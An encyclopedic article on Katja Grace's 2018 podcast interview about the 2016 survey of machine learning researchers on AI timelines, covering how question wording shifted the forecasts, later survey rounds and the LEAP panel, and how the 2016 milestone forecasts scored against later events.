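# Katja Grace's 2018 interview on expert AI forecasts and how far to trust them

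## The interview and the survey it discusses

Katja Grace studies when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach particular abilities and what is likely to follow. In 2018 she led AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California. She was also lead author of a survey in which 352 machine learning researchers estimated when machines would outperform people. Altmetric, a service that tracks attention to research, ranked the resulting paper the 16th most discussed of 2017. On 21 August 2018 Grace discussed the survey with Robert Wiblin in episode 40 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, a series on using your career to work on pressing world problems. Wiblin and Harris (2018) published the transcript as *How well can we actually predict the future?*

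AI Impacts was then about three years old and had the equivalent of about two full-time staff. Its researchers take questions too large to answer directly, such as whether AI will arrive suddenly, and break them into smaller ones that someone can answer with data, like how fast computer hardware gets cheaper or how much hardware would match a human brain. An opinion survey departed from that work, and Grace told Wiblin it was "kind of a weird thing for AI Impacts to do". She did not think the survey's main result should be anyone's main forecast.

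### Grace's argument

Grace began by noting that in survey after survey, AI experts have given widely different answers to the same question about dates, so most of them must be wrong. Their average could still be good, as it can be when people guess the number of jellybeans in a jar. Grace said that before the survey, she thought it was an open question whether this was true of AI dates.

Grace changed her mind because of how much the wording of a question affected the answers. Two questions that her team considered nearly equivalent drew answers of about 45 and 120 years. Averaging cancels random errors but not errors caused by wording, because everyone who reads the same question shares them, and nobody knows which wording gives the right average. She called the experts' direct answers about dates "a small amount of evidence" and said forecasters should give them much less weight.

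She still gave the forecasts some weight. She would expect many researchers to notice if human-level AI were only a few years away, so if many of them answer "50 years", that is some evidence that it is not three years away. But another of her remarks in the interview counts against this argument. Her respondents had named slightly later dates than earlier groups, even though machine learning had just had several very good years. Several people had suggested to her that researchers remember how others laughed at past optimism, and that they insist more firmly on sober forecasts the better the field is doing. If so, they would keep predicting late dates even when human-level AI was close and a warning mattered most.

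Later surveys are partly reassuring, because they show that researchers revise their forecasts when progress is conspicuous. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. In the six years before 2022, however, the date had moved by only one year.

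Grace trusted the respondents more on whether a danger was realistic than on when it might arrive. Machine learning researchers deal with how systems can fail in their daily work, but not with the social consequences of AI. Her example was an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the survey, that a system optimizing some variables will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

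Grace preferred to predict dates from measurements. Research had found that experts forecast worse than straight-line extrapolations and other simple models, and she pointed out that this is also a reason to use the simple models. Chess programs improved gradually for decades, so someone charting their progress could have predicted long in advance that they would beat the best human players. People could also use the history of technology to estimate how often sudden jumps occur, and her largest example of a jump was nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone was collecting such data. She had found two people who tracked the price of computing, but both had lost interest around 2014.

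Grace compared this neglect with the effort that goes into predicting climate change, which she thought was probably a less severe problem than the risks from AI. Wiblin put that effort at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Grace agreed with the comparison. The comparison is better evidence that AI forecasting is neglected than that it is feasible, since climate models start from well-understood physics and AI forecasters have nothing similar. She claimed only that the first steps should take little effort where people have done almost no work. She offered no date of her own and described herself as "pretty agnostic".

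Grace, Salvatier and colleagues were more hopeful about experts in their published paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), than Grace was in the interview. They conceded that political experts had forecast worse than crude extrapolation, but gave three reasons for optimism. Progress in many fields of research has been regular over long periods, AI experts could use that regularity, and an average of many predictions usually beats one person's. A forum post, *Does the AI survey paper say experts are biased in any direction?*, calls this passage the opposite of Grace's verdict in the interview. It adds that a hurried reader of the abstract could miss how badly two of the headline numbers conflict. The criticism is fair as to emphasis, because the abstract gives both numbers in one sentence without comment. Seven years later, Grace and colleagues stated explicitly that experts'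 predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

### How the survey worked

The team wrote to all 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading venues in machine learning, and 352 (21%) responded in May and June 2016. The invitation offered payment and did not mention the survey's content. Each person received a random subset of the questions, which took about 12 minutes. Grace thought respondents were probably "barely giving it any thought" as they filled it in, though 39% reported having previously thought a lot or a great deal about the timing of human-level AI.

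Grace was proudest of the preparation. The team sat with test respondents as they worked through drafts of the survey and asked after each question what they thought it meant. Some had missed the point entirely. For instance, people didn't notice the word "superintelligence" in a question about how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The team rewrote the questions and repeated the exercise several times.

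The central question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the results, reports that respondents were also told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to judge what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. This standard is more demanding than the one in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which asked only about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. A later date in the 2016 survey therefore need not mean that researchers had become more pessimistic.

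Each respondent supplied three points, each pairing a number of years with a probability. The team fitted a smooth rising curve to the three, using a standard family of curves called gamma distributions, and then averaged everyone's curves. If F<sub>i</sub>(t) is person i's probability that HLMI arrives within t years, the aggregate forecast for N people is

F(t) = [F<sub>1</sub>(t) + F<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + F<sub>N</sub>(t)] / N

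and the headline date is the t at which F(t) reaches 50%.

The survey's aggregate forecast averages respondents' probabilities at each date, not the dates themselves, so when opinion is split the result can fall in a gap between the camps. Suppose there are only two respondents. Ana gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 30. Ben gives the same probabilities for 50, 100 and 175 years. At year 40, Ana's curve is at about 95% and Ben's at about 5%, so the average is 50% and the headline forecast is "40 years", which neither of them believes. The type of average also affects the result. In a reanalysis of a later survey, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates switching from the mean curve to the median curve as having a high impact on the aggregate, and the choice of curve family as having almost none. Its author had very low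 confidence that the median was the better choice.

### What the researchers answered

The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years of 2016 and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. For the full automation of labor, a similar question about occupations, the 50% date was 122 years away. Individual forecasts ranged from near certainty within 10 or 15 years to almost no chance within a century. The respondents had little idea how widely they differed, and more than half told the team that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist.

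Forecasts varied partly with where respondents had studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it the same chance within 74. For the two largest national groups, the figures were 28 years (China) and 76 (United States). In a regression that controlled for citations, seniority, gender and question format, a North American degree was associated with a forecast almost three times as far off as an Asian one. The gap varied by job. Both groups' forecasts for truck driving were a little over 10 years, but for retail sales the Asian group's forecast was 10 years and the North American group's was 20.

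Grace had no confident explanation for the gap. In the interview she suggested that optimism about AI might be more acceptable in Asia, where researchers lack their American colleagues' memory of failed predictions, or that research in China might be going well. Three years later, in Filan's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, she leaned toward a cultural explanation, reasoning that people rely on culture when they have little contact with what they are estimating. The gap reappeared in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Wiblin pointed out that it also weakens the headline number. If members of a group share sources and habits of thought, a hundred of them do not provide a hundred independent opinions, and the combined date depends on how many people from each group happened to publish at two conferences.

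On the long-run effect of HLMI, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. The median answers were:

| Outcome for humanity | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% |

Grace found the 5% remarkable for a group of scientists describing their own field, but she allowed that it might be a "misuse of small probabilities". A 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues gives that worry some support. People who first saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X" gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in 2025 that nobody else had yet reproduced the effect, and that a person who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. She also reported that in the 2023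 survey the median was 5% even among people who had barely thought about the subject, so committed worriers cannot have produced it. "Extremely bad" covers more than literal extinction, however, so it is less clear what respondents had in mind.

By Grace's standard, the respondents had the expertise to judge Russell's argument, and 70% thought it pointed to a problem that was at least moderately important. Only about 8% thought the problem was more valuable to work on at that time than other problems in AI, and 63% thought it was less valuable. Nearly half wanted society to give safety research in general a higher priority, and about one in ten wanted it to have a lower one.

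The team also asked about an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. Respondents judged the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. About 29% thought this argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about an even chance, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Their doubt was mostly about speed, since in a separate question the median respondent gave a dramatic acceleration of technology a 20% chance within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty.

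Where researchers work may affect their views, and 82% of the 2016 sample worked in academia. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Interviewees in universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those in the leading AI companies.

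### Who did not answer

Four in five of the people the team contacted never replied. To see whether they differed from those who did, the team compared public records for 399 of them with records for 406 respondents (the paper does not explain why its text gives 352 respondents instead). Grace and colleagues called the differences small, which is right for region of origin but understates the differences in standing in the field. Non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,740 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. Neither difference is plausibly due to chance, so the survey underrepresents the most established researchers.

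According to the paper, this should not affect the dates, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI. That is a reasonable answer, but the regression covers only people who replied, so it cannot show whether eminent researchers who ignored the email think like those who replied. It also included only HLMI dates, not the answers about risk.

Even a full response would not have removed another possible bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Surveying specialists in neighboring fields is a partial check. In 2017, Toby Walsh asked a wider range of experts an almost identical question. The median dates were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, close to the 2057 that machine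 learning researchers gave when Grace's team asked the question in the same form.

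## How the wording of a question changed the answers

The team assigned questions at random in the 2016 survey, so it could test its wording by giving comparable groups different versions of a question. When two such groups give very different answers, the wording is probably the cause. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

The team asked some respondents when to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others when to expect the full automation of labor. It gave half of each group a probability, such as 50%, and asked for the year (fixed-probabilities questions). It gave the other half a date, such as 20 years from now, and asked for the probability (fixed-years questions).

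### Tasks and occupations

Experts gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation of labor within 122 years. Both questions set the same standard, and their definitions differed mainly in that HLMI covered every task while full automation of labor covered every occupation.

If occupations consist of tasks, the two dates are in the wrong order. Once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so full automation of labor can come before HLMI or together with it, but not after it. Let H(t) be the probability of HLMI within t years and L(t) the probability of full automation within t years. Anyone with consistent beliefs must then have

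L(t) ≥ H(t) for every t.

Respondents expected full automation to come much later than HLMI, the point at which machines can do every task. This gap appears in the median answers that AI Impacts published, before any curve fitting. Respondents asked to name a year gave HLMI an even chance within 40 years and full automation an even chance within 90 (the published paper prints 100). Those asked to name a probability gave HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and full automation a 0.01% chance, a thousandfold difference. Even the median date for automating a single job, AI researcher, was 50 years away, ten years after the median date for HLMI.

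No respondent gave both answers. But the groups were random, so each would presumably have answered much like the other if the team had swapped their questions. Many researchers must therefore have been ready to give either of two contradictory answers, depending on which question they got.

The two questions differed in more than the word "occupation", however. Before dating the full automation of labor, respondents dated the automation of four jobs (truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher), then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and dated that too. The HLMI group was not asked these job questions, but only that group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The gap therefore combines any effects of the change in definition, the job questions and the missing assumption. A survey with four groups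 would separate the first two effects by asking about tasks or occupations, each with and without the job questions. If the job questions caused the gap, asking them first would also make HLMI dates later.

Curve fitting also widened the gap. The fixed-years questions about labor covered at most 50 years, and the median respondent gave full automation a 3% chance by then, so any date beyond a century depends heavily on the shape of the curve the team chose. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a forum post by a former AI Impacts employee, adds that the fitted curves always rise to 100%, as if every respondent thought full automation would happen eventually. Without curve fitting, the medians are 50 years apart instead of 77, which is still a large gap.

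### Years and probabilities

The two forms of question should also give consistent answers. Anyone who puts the 50% date for HLMI at 40 years or sooner must give it at least a 50% chance within 40 years, so if the median date is 40 years, the median chance within 40 years should be 50%. But respondents asked for a probability gave 30%. The comparison is possible only because of a typo, since the team had meant to ask about 50 years, as it did for the jobs.

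The same check works wherever a year in one form matches a year in the other:

| Event and period | Median chance implied by fixed-probabilities answers | Median chance in fixed-years answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver, within 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver, within 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson, within 20 years | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon, within 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher, within 50 years | 50% | 10% |
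| HLMI, within 40 years | 50% | 30% |
| Full automation of labor, within 50 years | 10% | 3% |

The fixed-years form made the events look more distant in every row but the first. The team had seen the same tendency when it tested the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, so it is not limited to AI researchers. In a regression that controlled for region, citations, seniority and gender, Grace and colleagues found that people given the fixed-probabilities form gave HLMI dates about 30% sooner. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and it was much smaller than the gap between respondents from Asia and North America.

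The pattern is less regular for the narrow tasks, or milestones. AI Impacts had written that people "consistently" give later forecasts in the fixed-years form. But when Levermore (2023), who scored the milestone forecasts for the research group Rethink Priorities, compared the two forms for ten milestones, five came out later in the fixed-years form, three came out the same and two came out earlier. One of the five was a song good enough for the US Top 40. The median respondent expected an even chance of it in 10 years, but when respondents were asked for the chance within 10 years, the median answer was 27.5%. With only ten milestones, and about 12 to 26 respondents for each form of a question, some reversals would occur by luck even if the effect were universal. The comparison does show that a standard correction isn't reliable for any particular milestone date.

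### Possible explanations

Grace had no firm explanation for either gap. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, she suggested that people who hear "task" picture something that takes five minutes, while a job such as surgery makes them think of work that takes many hours to plan and carry out. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* offers a similar best guess, and notes that Grace had meant "task" to include whole occupations. Researchers could test the idea by giving survey respondents examples of long tasks, such as running a research project for a year, and checking whether they forecast later dates for HLMI.

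The post also suggests that people took the examples they had just seen as typical, and that the sample tasks were easier than the sample jobs. It proposes checking whether respondents who happened to receive harder sample tasks gave later HLMI dates. But the sample tasks cannot explain the whole gap, because it already existed in 2016, when the paper shows that the milestone questions came well after the HLMI question. The four sample jobs did come before the labor question, so they may have had this effect.

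An AI researcher whom the team interviewed while preparing the survey suggested another explanation. He thought that people understood "human level" as the level of a person with no particular skills, so they could sincerely expect human-level AI in 20 years and automated AI research in 60. He predicted that a question about occupations would get a very different answer, and Grace credited him with being right. The final definition compares machines with human workers at every task, which should have ruled out that reading, but Grace said that people don't read questions very carefully. The simplest test would be to ask respondents who had just given a date for HLMI whether the machine they had in mind could do surgery or AI research.

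In the preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues added that respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, but their own data count against this. In 2016, the median respondent expected machines to replace surgeons 20 years before replacing AI researchers. In 2023, the occupations that respondents most often named as among the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56). People who saw robotics as the main obstacle would more likely have named a manual trade.

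The preprint also suggests, more plausibly, that respondents may have read "full automation of labor" as a prediction that employers would replace their workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the labor question as requiring "economic deployment", although the question explicitly excluded adoption. Respondents hurrying through a 12-minute survey could make the same mistake as specialists writing a review. Interviewers could check by asking people whether they had counted jobs that machines could do but humans still held.

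Grace guessed that answers differed between the year and probability questions because people like to give low probabilities whenever they can. Someone asked for the chance of HLMI by a certain year gives a small number. Someone asked for the year when the chance reaches 90% has to accept the high probability and picks a distant year, which may still be sooner than the small numbers imply. A survey could test this by asking for the chance that HLMI will *not* have arrived by a given year. If people prefer low numbers, their answers should make HLMI look closer.

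Her guess cannot be right in its simplest form, because respondents readily gave high probabilities to events they thought were near. The median chance given for automating truck driving within 20 years was 75%. In 2023, more than a quarter of those asked for the chance of automating retail sales within 50 years answered 100%. Any reluctance to give high numbers seems to apply mainly to events that people find hard to imagine.

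### Earlier surveys and the use of averages

Grace told Wiblin that earlier surveys had basically used the one combination of event and form, out of four, that produces the soonest dates. They asked directly about HLMI in the fixed-probabilities form. The median dates in those surveys ranged from 2035 to 2050. For example, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reported a median between 2040 and 2050 for a 50% chance. If they had also asked half their respondents for probabilities, the combined date would probably have been later. Easier definitions of human-level AI also made the earlier surveys' dates sooner. Those dates are early only in comparison with an average of several wordings.

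In the 2016 paper, Grace and her colleagues averaged the two forms of the question with equal weight, because previous research on forecasting gave no clear guidance on which is more accurate. That research had found that real people answer the two forms differently, although an ideal forecaster's answers to both would be points on the same probability curve.

Averaging the answers to the two forms of question prevents an arbitrary choice of form from deciding the result, but it gives the right date only if the two sets of answers are wrong in opposite directions and by similar amounts. If HLMI is ten years away, or two hundred, both sets are wrong in the same direction, and so is their average. The average also depends on which versions of the question are included. The team averaged over the two forms but reported the answers about tasks and occupations separately.

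In AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 answers, Tom Adamczewski combined these as well. The combined 50% date was 2073, compared with 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation in the original analysis. Part of the change comes from his use of medians instead of means. He argued that having two headline results allows selective reporting, and he found that other writers had cited the HLMI date far more often than the full automation date, which is almost 70 years later.

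### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical to those in earlier rounds. Changes between rounds are therefore more informative than the forecast dates themselves. If a question's wording always makes people answer 20 years too late, the error cancels when one round is compared with another.

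Grace and colleagues give these aggregate forecasts for the three rounds:

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labor | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The gap between the two 50% dates was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The date for full automation of labor moved 26 years later in 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. Small samples may explain some of this movement, since 97 people answered the labor question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, compared with 774 in 2023. Averages also describe opinion on this question poorly, because Adamczewski found that for dates around 2080 to 2100, one large group of respondents thought full automation nearly certain and another thought it nearly impossible.

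The drop from 2022 to 2023 is better supported. Among people who answered the fixed-probabilities form of the question, both 50% dates changed by more than chance could plausibly explain. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but this does not explain the earlier HLMI date, because researchers from the original two conferences gave almost the same date as the others.

The difference between the two forms also persisted. In 2023, the aggregate 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities form and 34 years away in the fixed-years form. In 2016, the median respondent who named years gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, while the median respondent who named probabilities gave 30% for the same period. By 2023, the median time to a 50% chance had halved to 20 years, but the median probability given for 20 years was again 30%, so the inconsistency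 was as large as before.

The survey also provided a third way to estimate the date, using respondents' reports of past progress instead of their forecasts. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If an area covered a fraction f of the distance in w years, the rest would take w(1 − f)/f years at the same speed. For example, an area that covered 20% of the distance in five years would need another 20 years. In 2023, the median result was 19 years, close to the direct HLMI forecast (24 years) and far from the labor forecast (93 years). This gives some support to the earlier date, but the question covered only the tasks studied in each respondent's own area, which may be easier to automate than other tasks.

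The 2023 results fit Grace's expectation that more researchers would give near dates if human-level AI were close. Among respondents who named years, the median date for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 5 years away, compared with 15 in 2016. About one in seven gave HLMI an even chance by 2030.

The 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast is weaker support for Grace's expectation than it looks. The answers moved only after ChatGPT, so they do not show that researchers notice the approach of human-level AI before other people do. Forecasts for particular abilities also moved much less. For the 32 milestones in both later surveys, the 50% date came forward by one year on average, and 11 of the dates moved later. Dates that are already near have less room to move, but the size of the difference suggests that respondents had changed their general impression of the field more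 than their view of what was left to do.

AI Impacts has run a fourth survey. AlexChalk (2025) asked forum users for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". The front page of the AI Impacts blog listed no results from it in January 2026, and the April 2026 forecasting review still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey of experts.

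### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

More recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public. The panel, known as LEAP, soon had its own dispute about wording.

One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and completes years of research in days or weeks. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant without transformative effects. The announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

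The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that respondents had only these three scenarios and could not reject them all. No scenario described AI stagnating, and a list that starts with substantial progress may lead people to expect more of it. One of the panel's researchers replied that the question asked only for the best match, so the slow scenario also covers anything slower. That addresses the missing option, but the list may still have influenced the answers. To measure that influence, the institute would need to give a random half of the panel a different list, as Grace's team did with its questions. The researcher said that LEAP includes experiments on framing, with results to follow.

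Critics also pointed out that the question asked panelists what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest to reality, not how probable each scenario was. A panelist might see a 51% chance of rapid progress so obvious that everyone would agree on it, and a 49% chance of no progress. The probability-weighted average share for the rapid scenario is then 0.51 × 100% + 0.49 × 0%, or 51%, while the most likely share is 100%. Either is a reasonable answer, but only the first is also the panelist's probability of rapid progress. The institute accepted the point and changed its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

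The latest LEAP round to ask about human-level AI ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and gave a median date of 2050, according to Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"). The question defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. This is easier than HLMI, which requires machines to be better and cheaper at everything, including physical work. The panelists had also seen two and a half more years of progress than the researchers who answered in 2023, yet their date is three years later. LEAP includes economists and other experts from outside machine learning, and its questions are worded differently, so these two results alone are not enough to tell how much each of these factors contributed to the difference.

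## The forecasts checked against events

Grace told Wiblin and Harris that even if nobody knew how far to trust the survey's shorter forecasts, "in 10 years we will know how it went". Those ten years ended in mid-2026. Researchers can also check some much older predictions.

### Predictions before 2016

The computer scientist Donald Michie published the oldest known survey on when machines would reach human level. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, 67 British and American computer scientists took part in 1972. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that none chose 5 years, 1 chose 10, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50 and 26 chose more than 50. The median answer is 50 years. Grace noted in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that the form offered nothing between 20 and 50, so people who thought 35 may have rounded up. The poll counts against the common belief that early researchers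 always promised AI soon, since only 17 of the 63 who gave a date expected it within 20 years. Even so, 37 of the 63 had proved too optimistic by 2022, when the 50 years ran out.

People who volunteer a date in public tend to be more hopeful than similar people who answer surveys. The 65 public statements in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* have a median of about 30 years ahead, roughly a decade earlier than the survey answers. The collection is narrow. Open Philanthropy (2016) found that about 70% of the forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

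Wiblin asked Grace about the saying that AI is always 20 or 30 years away. It is false of individual predictions, which at any one time range from a few years to more than a century, but it has some support as a claim about the average. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found that statements made before 2000 put AI about as far in the future as those made after. Six statements from before 1980 all predicted AI sooner than the 30-year median, which would happen by chance with probability (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or 1.6%, but the much larger Michie poll shows no such optimism.

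A careful forecaster could keep predicting that human-level AI is the same number of years away, even though this looks like guesswork. If human-level AI had a 2.3% chance of arriving each year, the median wait would be 30 years, and it would still be 30 years after a decade without it.

In the data, people don't tend to predict that AI will arrive just before they die, contrary to another popular saying. If they did, older people would predict much shorter waits, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero.

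### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The 2016 survey's 32 milestones are a better test because they are specific enough to judge. Levermore judged them all in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Respondents had forecast when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. To allow for that year of work, Levermore used the median respondent's probability that each task would be feasible within five and a half years. Those probabilities added up to an expected total of about nine milestones. He judged that ten had been met, with a 90% range of 7 to 15.

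He then calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = [(f<sub>1</sub> − o<sub>1</sub>)² + (f<sub>2</sub> − o<sub>2</sub>)² + … + (f<sub>N</sub> − o<sub>N</sub>)²] / N

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Respondents gave a 90% chance that AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, and it did, so the forecast's score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. They gave a 50% chance that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. Levermore judged that it still could not, so the forecast's score is (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25.

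The average score over all 32 milestones was 0.21. In Levermore's published table, nineteen milestones score 0.01 each, seven score 0.25, and six score 0.81 because they happened although the forecast was only 10%. The total is 0.19 + 1.75 + 4.86 = 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21. Five of the six that scored 0.81 involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and writing Python.

The score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.22 someone would have got by expecting nine milestones, without knowing which, and giving all 32 a 28% chance. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. The respondents were about right on the overall pace, but their knowledge of particular tasks barely improved the score. Levermore judged the forecasts more favorably because the score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled them among the milestones. But he shuffled them only once, and the average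 over all possible shuffles of his table is about 0.27. A shuffled forecast is also easier to beat than a flat 28%, because it is confidently wrong more often.

Levermore also tested whether the dates leaned early or late. Multiplying every wait by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (his summary and main text differ), and dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Applying his stated rounding rule to his published table gives scores of 0.24 and 0.25, so the differences are smaller, but the original dates still do best.

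That result depends on a few disputed judgements. Levermore ruled that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would get high grades, but other people disagreed. If essays and translation at the level of an untrained bilingual person both counted as met, the original dates would score 0.26 and the sooner dates 0.25. The sample is also small, with only seven forecasts at 50% and one at 90%.

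Levermore thought his rounding was unfair to the experts. He used the last probability a respondent had reached, so a task given a 10% chance at three years and 50% at ten counted as 10% in between. But for Angry Birds, the rounding helped the experts. The median answers were 50% at four years and 90% at six, which suggests about 80% at five and a half years and a penalty of 0.64. Drawing straight lines between the points for all 32 milestones gives a total score of 0.22, so the rounding made little difference overall.

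The word "feasible" is a harder problem. Levermore's count of ten is probably low, because he could count only what labs had publicly done, and a lab may be able to do something it has never tried.

### The same questions in 2022

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Alexander judged the 2016 forecasts for himself in 2023 and at first found them astonishingly good. Six milestones had come earlier than the median date and six later. Only the Angry Birds milestone had missed the date by which respondents were 90% sure it would be reached.

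Alexander then looked at the answers from the 2022 survey and found that they were inaccurate. Nine milestones came sooner than the new respondents expected, and none came later. They predicted that AI would play poker at championship level in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had done it in 2019. Respondents may have assumed that a question about something already achieved had to mean something else. But Alexander found that their forecasts were also too late for five milestones that ChatGPT met three months after the survey. The median forecasts for those ranged from four to ten years.

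Alexander suspects that people choose a distance that sounds right, such as five to ten years for a task of medium difficulty, whatever the current year is. On this account, the 2016 group did well because AI happened to achieve the medium tasks five to ten years later. If respondents had kept the same distances, their dates would have moved by six years between the surveys. The median move was three years, halfway between that and no change. Some answers did respond to progress. The date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved from 2051 to 2027.

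### The milestones after ten years

Grace and colleagues reported that the experts gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being met within ten years. Even with well-calibrated forecasts, we would expect some of those 20 to be unmet by then and some of the other 12 to be met. By early 2023 Levermore had counted eight of the 20 as met, and school essays bring the total to nine. Angry Birds, laundry and LEGO are the clearest apparent misses. A full count would need new judgements on the remaining eight, which include phone banking, reading aloud and several video games.

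The table compares eight milestones and one job with events up to late 2026. The dates come from the survey's combined forecasts.

| Task | 50% date | State of the evidence | The forecast date was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | Unmet in 2023 | At least four years too early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2022 | No sign of shop-level quality and speed | Probably over four years too early |
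| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Met by 2021 | About three years too late |
| Assemble any LEGO set with non-specialized robot hardware | 2024 | Unmet in 2023 | Probably too early |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Met in 2023 | Up to three years too late |
| Produce a song that experienced listeners take for a new Taylor Swift song | 2027 | Unmet in 2023 | Not yet due |
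| Truck driver (whole job) | 2027 | Driverless cars in wide use, trucks unclear | Not yet due |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | Met from December 2025, with extra time | About 24 years too late |
| Prove publishable theorems routinely and autonomously | 2059 | Nearly met | Over 30 years too late |

**Language and code.** The essay forecast was exactly right or three years late, depending on the method. The median answer from respondents who named a year was seven years, or 2023, and combining them with those who named probabilities moved the date to 2026. The Python milestone is awkward to judge because the system was to receive only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, whereas language models are trained on many copies of the standard sorting programs. The condition matters less now that models handle much harder work.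 ScienceBlog, summarizing Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, reports that AI went from fixing 60% of the real software bugs in a standard test to fixing nearly all of them in a year.

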